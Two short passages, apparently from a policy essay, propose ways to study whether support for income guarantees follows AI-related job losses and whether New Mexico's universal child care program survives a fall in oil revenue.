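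Researchers could test whether opinion follows job losses by interviewing the same people every year in occupations that AI is changing quickly. They would need to include people who keep their jobs, and ask each time about a guarantee with a stated tax cost. If support rose only among people who had been laid off, majority support might come too late. Researchers could also test Saint-Paul's prediction by checking lobbying records to see whether supermarkets and carmakers take different sides when a legislature considers taxing profits to fund cash payments.

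New Mexico's free child care may give the clearest evidence on whether universal benefits last, since most other states still limit help to low-income families. When its oil revenue next falls sharply, the state will have to decide whether to keep rich families in the program, exclude them, or cut the service for everyone. Researchers could then compare its choice with what states with means tests do in the same recession.
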